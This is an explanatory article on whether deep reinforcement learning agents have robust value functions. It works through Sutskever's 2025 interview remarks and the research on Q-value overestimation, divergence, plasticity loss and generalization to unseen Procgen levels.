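# Do Deep Learning Agents Have Robust Value Functions? Value Estimation and Generalization

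## What a value function is and what would make one robust

A value function is an estimate of how well things will go from a given situation onward. The term is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A chess player who loses a queen by mistake uses something like a value function to recognize at once that the game has gone wrong, even if checkmate is thirty moves away. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to make this estimate from the agent's own experience. Engineers have used such networks to train Atari-playing agents, Go programs, robots and language models. Researchers can measure how reliable the estimates are outside the situations the agent trained on, and a comparison with people brought the question to a wider audience in late 2025.

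### Sutskever's argument

On 25 November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a long interview with Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, and was chief scientist of OpenAI until 2024. He then founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary posted the same day, SSI had raised $3 billion and little else was known about it.

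The argument starts from a puzzle about the models of 2025, which did very well on hard tests but had an effect on the economy that lagged far behind their scores. They also made strange mistakes. When a user pointed out a bug, a model might fix it but introduce a second, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Sutskever offered two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or the people who choose the training tasks may take inspiration, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests on which their company wants to look good. The second explanation also assumes that models generalize poorly, because practice on contest problems would do little harm to a learner that carried the skill over to ordinary work. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and one who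 practises for 100 hours and also does really well. He and Patel would both bet on the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks the models are like the first student, but even more so.

Value functions are meant to speed up learning. In what Sutskever calls naive reinforcement learning, which he believes produced OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, the model takes thousands of steps to produce a solution, and the solution's score becomes the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it has finished. With a value function, it could judge a thousand steps into a math problem that its approach was hopeless, and use that judgment to discourage the choice that led there. Patel objected that DeepSeek had doubted in its own paper whether a network could learn to value unfinished reasoning, because there are so many possible paths and a wrong idea often leads to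 a correction later. Sutskever called this "lack of faith in deep learning" and said he fully expected value functions to come into use.

Sutskever called the human value function "very, very robust", with a few exceptions around addiction. In his example, a teenager learning to drive gets no outside score for each turn of the wheel, but senses immediately how badly it is going and can drive after about ten hours. He suspects that emotions are part of the value function, citing a patient who lost all emotion to brain damage and could then hardly decide anything. He thinks that because emotions are fairly simple, they still serve people in a world so unlike the one in which they evolved. He also offered hunger as a counterexample, if it counts as an emotion, because it misguides people who live among plentiful food.

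Sutskever told Patel that value functions would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything one can do with a value function one can do without it, just more slowly. He considers the fundamental problem to be that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", and he does not quite say that a better value function would fix this. A value function might help an agent learn faster from its experience without improving how well what it learns carries over to new situations.

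Sutskever grants that evolution may have given people a large head start in sight and movement. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving, though he had seen very little of the world. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He infers that people have better general learning machinery than models do. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since evolution could also have supplied something general that happens to help with mathematics. Sutskever also allows that human neurons may do more computing than anyone thinks, which would make human learning harder to copy.

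Later in the interview, he extended the point to safety. He said alignment is difficult because a system's abilities to learn human values and to optimize them are both fragile, and he asked whether both weaknesses are instances of unreliable generalization. He added that nobody can yet say what would happen if generalization were much better.

All of this rests on anecdote and analogy. Nobody in the interview measures a value function, human or artificial, and Sutskever declined to describe the principle he believes is missing. SSI's own work cannot yet provide evidence, so it has to come from other people's experiments. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the company published no research in its first two years. In late August 2026, an investor's hints and unverified rumours pointed to a first model, which the company had not confirmed.

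The claim that one can always do without a value function assumes that a score eventually arrives. Evolutionary methods keep whichever policies score best without estimating value, and they find good policies when the search is small enough or the time long enough. But the teenager on an empty road gets no score, so the value function is the only teaching signal available. Also, two training methods can reach the same score on the training tasks and still produce agents that behave differently elsewhere. Whether a value function matters for generalization therefore depends on how its estimates affect behaviour, and understanding that requires the definitions.

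### The quantities

At each step an agent is in some state s. For a chess program the state is the position on the board; for a language model it is the prompt plus everything written so far. The agent picks an action a (a move, a motor command, the next fragment of text) by its policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s. It then receives a reward r, a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The return is the total reward from time t onward, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 on what comes later:

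Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Two value functions and a difference follow from it, with E standing for the average over everything that chance might bring:

V(s) = E[Gₜ], starting in state s and following π

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ], starting in s, taking action a first and following π afterwards

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage, A, is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Suppose a robot stands at a fork where going left has a Q of 0.8 and going right has a Q of 0.4, and it goes each way half the time. Then V is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If training changes the policy so that the robot always goes left, V rises to 0.8 although nothing about the fork has changed. A value depends on both the state and the policy, just as the same chess position is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner.

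Reward is what an agent receives now, while value is a forecast of the reward it will go on to receive. A winning chess position, for example, has a high value even though it gives no immediate reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook (Bista, 2026), puts confusing the two first in a list of practical pitfalls. The environment or its designer supplies the rewards, but the agent has to estimate the values from experience, which is much harder.

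A reward model is a learned network that scores a finished output, for example by predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. Patel suggested that a language model that grades another model's answers could be called a value function, but by the definitions above, a model that grades finished answers is a reward model. To be a value function, it would have to predict from a partial answer the grade that the model writing it will end up with. Given the same bad start, the predicted grade would have to be higher for a model strong enough to recover than for a weaker one.

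"Values" can also mean values in the ethical sense, the things people care about. These correspond more closely to the choice of reward than to a forecast of reward. An agent rewarded for cigarette sales could have a flawless value function. Sutskever's remark about the fragile learning of human values concerns the ethical sense, while his remark about the young driver concerns the forecast. The two are easily confused in discussions of emotions, and Patel was unsure whether the drives that evolution built into the brainstem are better called a value function or a reward function.

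### Learning the estimates

An agent can learn values in two basic ways, and a small example shows the difference. The agent always moves from Start to Middle, and then from Middle to a goal that gives a reward of 1. The discount is 0.9. The true value of Middle is 1, because the reward comes on the next step, and the true value of Start is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both estimates begin at 0. After each episode (one run from Start to the goal), the agent moves each estimate halfway toward a target, so the step size is 0.5.

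Monte Carlo learning updates value estimates after the episode ends, using the observed return as the target. In the first episode, the return was 0.9 from Start and 1 from Middle. The estimate for Start becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the estimate for Middle becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Bootstrapping uses as its target the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + 0.5 × [r + 0.9 × V(next state) − V(s)]

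In the first episode, the agent gets no reward when it leaves Start, and its estimate for Middle is still 0, so its estimate for Start stays at 0. The estimate for Middle then rises to 0.5 because the agent receives a reward for reaching the goal. In the second episode, the target for Start is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate for Start rises to 0.225. The estimate for Middle then rises to 0.75.

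| After episode | Start, Monte Carlo | Start, bootstrapping | Middle, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.7875 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Bootstrapping is the worse method in this corridor, but it has two advantages elsewhere. The agent can learn in the middle of an episode, which matters when episodes are long or never end, and it makes better use of what it already knows. Suppose an agent has seen state B eight times, with a final reward of 1 on six occasions and 0 on two. It has seen state A once, immediately before one of the visits to B that ended in 0. Monte Carlo learning values A at 0, the only return that has followed it. Bootstrapping, repeated over the same data until the values settle, puts A at 3/4, because A leads to B and B is worth 3/4. The Monte Carlo value fits the past data perfectly, but the bootstrapped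 value will be more accurate on future visits if what happens after B does not depend on how the agent got there. So the way an agent learns values can affect how well they generalize, even in a problem with two states.

For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, bootstrapping provably converges to the true values if the update steps are small enough. Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. Because all states share the network's weights, it outputs an estimate even for states it wasn't trained on. This sharing makes generalization possible, but it also means that an update meant for Start can shift the estimate for Middle. Bista's list of pitfalls includes assuming that convergence with a table carries over to networks.

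### Three tests

Sutskever never defines "robust". For a learned value function, the word can reasonably refer to three properties, and a network can have one without the others.

A robust value function's estimates should stay accurate under distribution shift, when the agent meets situations that differ from those in training. To test this, a researcher can put the agent in new states, run its policy many times from each, and compare the average return with the network's output. The returns have to come from the agent's actual policy, even if that policy performs badly. For example, a robot might get a reward of 1 for each door it opens, and open nearly every door in its laboratory but only one in ten in a new building. The correct value for a door in the new building is then about 0.1. A network that outputs 0.1 there passes the test even though the robot usually fails to open the door,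 while a network that still outputs 0.95 does not.

Stability during training is a separate requirement. The policy keeps changing while the value network learns, which changes both the correct values and the mix of states the network learns from. The network is stable if its estimates keep up with these changes. Otherwise, they may grow absurdly large or become inaccurate for states the network once estimated correctly.

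Last, the estimates should still rank options correctly when a system picks options for their high scores. A low average error does not guarantee this. Suppose a game position has 1,000 legal moves, and a network correctly values 999 of them at 0.5 but gives 0.9 to the remaining move, which loses immediately and should be valued at 0. The network's average error is only 0.0009, but a program that plays the highest-scoring move will lose every time it reaches this position. A network that adds 10 to every correct value has a much larger average error, but this is harmless because the ranking stays correct.

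Sutskever's human examples fit these headings fairly well. The young driver's sense of how things are going stays accurate in a new situation. Hunger is an old estimate that became inaccurate as the world changed. Addiction looks most like a failure of ranking, in which a person keeps choosing something that scores highly on an inner signal but does them no good. None of his examples concern stability.

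### Four routes from a wrong value to a wrong action

A wrong value estimate causes harm only when it affects the agent's actions. It can affect them in four ways, which differ greatly in how much harm they allow.

The mildest is noise in a baseline. Many methods train the policy directly: they raise or lower the probability of an action in proportion to G − b(s), where G is the return that followed and the baseline b(s) is an estimate of what the agent could have expected. Say two actions bring returns of 10 and 11. With a baseline of 10.5 the better action gets a push of +0.5 and the worse one −0.5. With a baseline of 0 the pushes are +11 and +10, so training encourages whichever action the agent happens to try, and the difference between them emerges only after many attempts. Yet the average direction of learning is the same in both cases. The probabilities of all the actions in a state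 must add up to 1, so any push that depends on the state alone cancels out:

Σₐ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the direction in which the policy's weights would change. A bad baseline adds noise and slows training, but it doesn't change the average update. Sutskever is right that this route works without a value function, only more slowly, and some laboratories now train language models without a critic (the learned value network). The baseline cancels out on average only if G is the return that the agent actually observed.

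When an estimate stands in for part of the return, its errors carry over into the values the agent learns, which Bista describes under the heading "Errors can bootstrap into future errors." If the agent in the corridor wrongly believes that Middle is worth 2, bootstrapping pulls its estimate for Start toward 1.8, twice the true value. Discounting shrinks the error as it passes back to earlier states, but at a discount of 0.99, an error of 1 still amounts to 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. Further visits to Middle would correct the error, but an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings, or avoids Middle, never makes them. If the agent uses a network, the inflated value of Start may also push Middle's value up again through the shared weights.

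An agent can also act on the scores directly. Some agents take the action with the highest Q, and some programs search through many possible continuations and compare the values at the ends. Both methods favor options with high scores, and a score can be high because the option is good or because the estimate is wrong. Acting on the scores requires no further training, so an error that never showed up in practice can determine the next move. More search gives more chances of finding such an error, but it can also help by replacing some estimates with outcomes that the program has worked out exactly. Which effect is larger depends on the system.

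The remaining route is not visible in the scores. Designers often give the policy and the value function one network with two outputs, so both use the same internal features. Training the value output therefore changes the features available to the policy. Suppose each level of a game has its own background, and some levels take longer than others. The background helps predict the return but is irrelevant to whether to jump. A policy that shares features with the value function may still come to depend on the background and fail when the background is new. Deleting the value output after training would not fix this. Sharing features can also help the policy, if predicting the return forces the network to represent something the policy needs.

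The first of these routes is the only one consistent with the idea that a value function just affects how fast an agent learns. The other three can change what an agent does in new situations, so in systems that use them, efficient learning and good generalization are harder to separate than Sutskever's remark suggests. The same tests and routes apply to Atari agents, Go programs, robots and language models, but the consequences of failing a test differ. An inaccurate value network may only lengthen a language model's training somewhat if it served just as a baseline and shared no features with the policy. But it can make a Go program lose the game if the program uses it throughout the search.

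## Q-learning agents whose value estimates inflate and drift

A Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest Q and also trains on the highest Q in the next state, so an error in Q can affect both its play and its learning. Atari games made these errors easy to measure, because a researcher can let the agent keep playing and compare the points it collects with the points the network predicted.

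### Deep Q-learning step by step

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes this update, where α is the step size:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This is bootstrapping, except that the target always uses the action with the highest estimated value in s′, even if the agent then takes a different one. The agent can learn the value of always acting greedily while it sometimes takes random actions to explore. Researchers call this off-policy learning because the agent learns about one policy from data produced by another.

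The deep Q-network, or DQN, which DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2015, reached human-level scores in many Atari games with the screen's pixels as its only view of the game. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe it, the network has about 1.5 million weights. It takes in the last four frames and outputs one Q-value for each possible action. Training repeats four operations:

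1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q, or a random action with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps.
2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a memory that holds a million transitions.
3. Every four steps, it draws 32 stored transitions at random, computes a target for each and adjusts the weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target.
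4. Every 10,000 steps, it copies the network's weights into a second network, the target network, which supplies the Q-values for the targets until the next copy.

Training samples at random from a replay buffer because successive frames are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order would keep fitting to the last few seconds of play. The random samples mix old and new experience, but much of it comes from earlier versions of the policy. The target network keeps the targets fixed for a while, because otherwise every update would change the target along with the estimate.

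### Why the highest estimate is too high

Take a state with ten actions, all truly worth 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is not. It lies below some number x only if all ten do, which happens with probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x. With φ for the normal density, the average of the highest estimate is

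E[max] = ∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

For errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, this maximization bias is (m − 1)/(m + 1) with m actions, or 0.82 with ten. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that the errors need not be independent. If m actions have equal true values and their errors sum to zero, with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is still too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C = 1, that is one third. This bound holds whether the errors come from random rewards, too little data or a network too rigid to fit the true values.

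Bootstrapping passes the bias back to earlier states. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an action in an earlier state leads to this one with no reward. The action's target averages 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52, although its true value is 0. If the earlier state also has ten such actions, with fresh errors of the same size, its highest estimate averages 1.52 + 1.54 = 3.06. One state further back, the average is 4.57, and along a very long chain it approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154. The bias is usually smaller in actual training, because repeated updates average out some of the noise. The errors also differ from state to state, so an action can rank highest only because it leads to states whose values the network overestimates.

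Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010 for value tables, keeps two sets of estimates. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. In the example, the chosen action's error averages 1.54 in the first set but 0 in the second, because the second set's errors had no part in the choice. Double DQN applies the idea at almost no cost by letting the current network pick and the target network evaluate:

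target = r + γ · Q_target(s′, the action with the highest Q_current in s′)

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the bias by running the trained agents and comparing their predicted values with the discounted returns they collected. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor they grew so large that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the actual returns, and its training was steadier.

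| Median score (0% = random play, 100% = human tester) | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start, up to 5 minutes | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Start from a position in a human expert's game, up to 30 minutes | 47.5% | 88.4% |

The two rows differ in playing time as well as starting position, so DQN's drop from 93.5% to 47.5% is not purely a failure to generalize. Still, Double DQN's lead over DQN almost doubled when the agents started from positions they had not reached themselves. More accurate value estimates did not always come with higher scores. DQN played Pong perfectly while slightly overestimating its future rewards, and switching to Double DQN lowered the Centipede score from 63% to 21%.

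Double DQN reduced overestimation but did not eliminate it, because its target network is an old copy of the current network and the two share many of their errors. Ten years later, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN and Double DQN had both scored 0 in the 2015 tests. The paper's own algorithm trains two Q-functions, each of which evaluates the other's choices. It reduced overestimation in 42 games, beat Double DQN in 47 and raised the aggregate score by 31%. Using two entirely separate networks lowered the estimates further, often too far, but raised the score by only 23%, so reducing the bias further no longer reliably improved play. The two functions apparently learn better when they share features, even though sharing also makes their errors more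 alike.

### When estimates diverge

Estimates can also grow without any maximum being involved. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, work through a classic example with two states and one weight, w. The first state has the estimate w, the second has 2w, and the first leads to the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the agent only ever updates the first state, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1:

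w ← w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

Each update moves the first estimate toward the second, but because the two share the weight w, the second moves away twice as fast. After 100 updates, w is more than 11,000 times its starting value.

The estimates grow here because the agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the "deadly triad" in their standard textbook. Removing any one of the three would stop the growth. If the agent stored each state's estimate separately in a table, the second estimate would not change and the first would settle just below it. If it used observed returns as targets instead of bootstrapping, the target would always be 0. If it followed the policy it was learning about, it would update the second state several times for each update to the first, which would pull w back toward 0.

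DQN has all three ingredients, so the 2018 team tested how often it diverges, using 336 settings on 57 Atari games with three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Estimates above 100 were common, and some passed a million, but none grew without limit and most came back down. Estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning without a target network, but in only about 10% with Double DQN. Bootstrapping later also helped. With plain Q-learning, estimates exceeded 100 in 94% of runs when the target bootstrapped after one step, and in 21% when it included ten steps of observed reward.

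Most runs with impossible value estimates scored badly, but a few with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly. With plain Q-learning, larger networks diverged in 67% of runs, compared with 53% for small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to diverge less because they would behave more like tables. The best scores, however, also came from the larger networks.

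*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) examines when an update is a contraction, meaning that it is certain to shrink the largest error. The paper uses a simplified analysis of that condition to build an algorithm that stayed stable on simulated control tasks without a target network or a second Q-function. Target networks are therefore one of several ways to prevent divergence. The more general issue is how much an update in one state disturbs the estimates in others.

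### What bootstrapping does to generalization

Generalization and this disturbance both come from the weights that all states share, so training can become more stable if the network generalizes less. There is evidence that bootstrapping causes networks to generalize less.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured interference, the effect of one example's update on another example, as the inner product of their gradients, the directions in which each example would move the weights. If interference is positive, learning from one example also reduces the error on the other. In one experiment, an agent saw a small window of a picture and could move the window or guess what the picture showed. Given enough training pictures, Double DQN agents with low interference tended to do worse on new pictures relative to the old ones.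 Ordinary image classifiers showed the opposite relationship. But with all training-set sizes pooled, the trend for the Q-learning agents was too weak to be clear, and the number of training pictures mattered far more than interference did.

Bengio and colleagues' Atari measurements are more direct. They updated a network on one moment of recorded play and checked how its error changed up to 30 steps before and after. A network that learned to copy a trained agent's final values also improved on the neighbouring moments. With Q-learning, this improvement was more than ten times smaller. They attribute part of the difference to conflicting targets. For example, if successive moments have estimates of 1, 2, 1, 2, with no rewards or discounting, bootstrapping pulls the first estimate up and the second down. But the two screens look almost the same, so the network tends to move both estimates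 in the same direction, and correcting one makes the other worse. When the targets relied more on observed rewards and less on bootstrapping, the gradients of neighbouring moments pointed in more similar directions.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why bootstrapping learns the jagged parts of a value function before the smooth ones. If every estimate is too high by 1 and γ is 0.99, the next state's estimate is also too high, so the update registers an error of only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the errors instead alternate between +1 and −1 from one state to the next, the update registers an error of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. In a table, the alternating error therefore disappears 199 times as fast as the uniform one. In general, an error pattern that is multiplied by λ when averaged over next states fades at the rate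 1 − γλ. Monte Carlo learning removes all patterns at the same rate.

This order is a poor one for training a neural network, because the network fits sharp differences between neighbouring states early and learns the broad structure that would carry over to new states late. To see whether this happens in practice, Lyle and colleagues recorded how an update in each state changed the estimates in all the others. In Atari games with frequent rewards, trained DQN agents resembled lookup tables more than untrained networks did. Agents trained without any reward, which had no sharp differences to fit, did not become more like lookup tables.

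If the order of learning hurts generalization, a fresh network that copies the trained agent should generalize better. The same team tested this with agents trained by PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy directly with the help of a critic. The copies did at least about as well as the originals on new game levels, and clearly better in several games, though the size of the gain varied a lot between games. But the copies learned the agents' policies, not their values, so the experiment shows that something in the original training hurt generalization but doesn't show that the critic was the cause.

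### Networks that stop learning

To keep up with a changing policy, a value network also needs plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that standard networks can lose it almost completely. They trained an image classifier on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of picture. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse. The training involved neither rewards nor bootstrapping, so Q-learning can't be the root cause of the loss.

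Dohare and colleagues then trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the environment never changed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode, and most units in its network had gone dormant. Penalizing large weights largely worked as a remedy, as did continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values. Some popular techniques, including dropout and normalization, made the loss of plasticity worse in their tests.

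Agents with replay buffers can also suffer from "primacy bias", which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. Because the buffer fills gradually, the network trains most often on its earliest experience and overfits to it. One remedy is to reset the last layers periodically and let them relearn from the buffer. Resetting the whole network causes sharp drops in performance, according to *AltNet* (2025), which also states that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) has since offered a unified theory of plasticity loss and a remedy that reweights stored samples during training.

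The newest evidence suggests that plasticity loss is only part of the problem. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents with soft actor-critic, a method whose critic bootstraps from a replay buffer, and added controlled amounts of noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier. Combining resets with layer normalization, a common stabilizer, worked worse than resets alone. In the hardest noisy settings, the main failure was still instability in the bootstrapped updates.

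### Larger critics and longer horizons

In most of deep learning, bigger networks with more data do better. For a long time this was not true of value networks, and one reason may be how they are trained. Value networks usually learn by regression, where the network outputs one number and training reduces its squared distance from a target. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) uses classification instead. The network assigns probabilities to a row of fixed values, and its estimate is the probability-weighted average of those values. If the fixed values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a target of 2.3 can become a probability of 0.7 on 2 and 0.3 on 3. The network is then trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The version that worked best, HL-Gauss, spreads the target over about six neighbouring values in a bell shape.

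This small change raised scores by about 30% on single Atari games with one type of large network, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 when one network learned many games, and by 67% in large-scale robotic manipulation. Farebrother and colleagues credit the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. The math fits that explanation, since the gradient at the network's output grows in proportion to the error under squared error but is bounded under cross-entropy. Classification also keeps estimates within the range of the fixed values, so a sensible range rules out estimates in the millions. But it does not remove maximization bias, because the target still takes the maximum over the same uncertain estimates.

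More data does not shorten the chain of bootstrapped updates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more data helps offline agents, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. It gave four standard methods up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount, on four simulated tasks, including moving eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The tasks were easier than real ones because the agents received exact states instead of images, and goals that might require generalization beyond the data were removed. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. Enlarging the network 35 times, to 591 million weights, did not change that.

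Park and colleagues blame the horizon, the number of steps between an action and its eventual result. They tested this with a simulated combination lock, in which the agent must choose correctly between two actions in each of up to 4,096 states. One wrong choice sends it back to the start. Ordinary DQN passes value information back one state at a time, and each transfer can add error. For the longest lock, a version that bootstraps only every 64 steps needs 64 transfers instead of 4,096. As the lock grew longer, ordinary DQN's performance fell faster, and its Q-values had larger errors. Both versions had the same correct values to learn, so the difficulty of representing those values can't explain the gap.

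Bootstrapping less often also improved results on the robot tasks. The team's own method, SHARSA, shortens the policy's horizon too, and it generally made the best use of extra data. With longer steps between bootstraps, the rewards in between come from the recorded behaviour and not from the policy the agent is trying to learn, so any mistakes in the recordings enter the target. In these experiments, the reduction in accumulated bootstrapping error clearly outweighed this other kind of error.

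*TQL* (2026) studies transformers, the architecture behind language models, as value networks. Transformers use attention to set how much each part of the input counts, and this attention collapses as the networks grow. Preventing the collapse lets performance improve with size. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses drift in the overall size of the values, which can grow as the policy and critic train on each other. Dividing the critic's training error by the current scale of its values stopped the drift without changing which values are correct. Other designs limit the size of weights or features inside the critic, but *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that such designs have not fully resolved overfitting and instability in critics that train from replay buffers.

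Runaway growth in value estimates is thus largely solved for standard tasks, though heavy noise can still cause instability. Overestimation remains widespread, but it is usually mild enough that reducing it further helps little. The remedies for long horizons and lost plasticity work only in particular settings. The weak generalization that bootstrapping encourages has received the least attention, partly because most of these studies tested agents on the same games and tasks they were trained on. An agent can do well on those tests even if its value estimates would be badly wrong on the next level.

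## Game agents tested on levels they have not seen

Testing whether an agent generalizes requires levels it has never played, and the standard Atari games have few that can be held out for this. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates every level. The program varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. Researchers train an agent on a fixed set of levels, usually 200 or 500, and then test it on new ones without further training.

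Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. With small sets, the agents did much better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, the researchers imitated Atari by giving agents the levels in a fixed order, so that an agent reached the second level only by finishing the first. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A high score on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly like the ones in Atari, is therefore weak evidence of general skill.

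### The same action but a different value

Part of the overfitting may come from the value function. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use two levels of the Procgen game Ninja as an example. Both start with the character on the same kind of platform with the same kind of obstacles, and in both the right move is to go right, toward the goal. The levels differ in their backgrounds and in length: a standard PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 10. With a discount of 0.99, the two starting positions are worth

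10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.86 and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05

The agent sees only part of the level, so the first screen doesn't show how far away the goal is. But one level has a black background and the other a blue one, so a critic can get both values right by associating black with 7.86 and blue with 6.05. This association is useless on a new level. If short and long levels are equally common, the best estimate for the start of a new level is the average, 6.95. A critic that is more accurate than this on the training levels must have memorized something about them.

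Raileanu and Fergus found signs of such memorization. They tracked the value estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 Ninja levels as it played one of them. The estimate rose almost linearly from start to finish, as the true value does, although the screens alone could not show how many steps remained. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this linear trend.

PPO's policy and critic usually share features, so this memorization can harm the policy too. Giving each its own network avoids the sharing, but Raileanu and Fergus report that an earlier attempt at this failed badly. In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020), agents with two separate networks learned far less than agents with a shared one, even on their training levels, and in many games they made no visible progress. The signal for training a policy is noisy and often sparse, and without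 the denser signal from predicting values, the policy network had trouble learning useful features.

The alternative that Raileanu and Fergus propose, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), keeps a separate value network but trains the policy network to predict advantages as an extra task. The targets come from the value network. At each step, it gives an error

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the advantage target is a weighted sum of this error and later ones:

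Âₜ = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the sum looks ahead before it relies on the value estimates.

Advantages should depend less than values on the length of the level. Suppose the character in Ninja wastes one step and then continues as usual. This lowers the return by 0.08 in the short level and 0.06 in the long one, a difference of 0.02, whereas the values differ by 1.81. But a fatal mistake loses the whole value, 7.86 in the short level and 6.05 in the long one, so in that case the advantages differ as much as the values do. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps.

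A second version, IDAAC, adds a network that takes the policy network's features from two moments in the same episode and predicts which came first. The policy network learns to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which discourages it from encoding how much of the level remains, though the value network can still encode this.

The two versions trained on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps. The scores below are averages over all 16 games, scaled so that PPO scores 100 on the training levels and 100 on the new ones. UCB-DrAC, the previous best method, alters the images during training to make the agent less sensitive to appearance. PPG is the method from *Phasic Policy Gradient*.

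| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG was the best method on the training levels, but DAAC beat it by 10 points on new ones. IDAAC's further gain of 1.4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 between runs. To find out which part of DAAC mattered, Raileanu and Fergus tested two variants on four games. One predicted values instead of advantages in the policy network, and the other predicted advantages but used a single network. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels. Since the first variant still had a separate value network, a better critic can't fully explain DAAC's gain.

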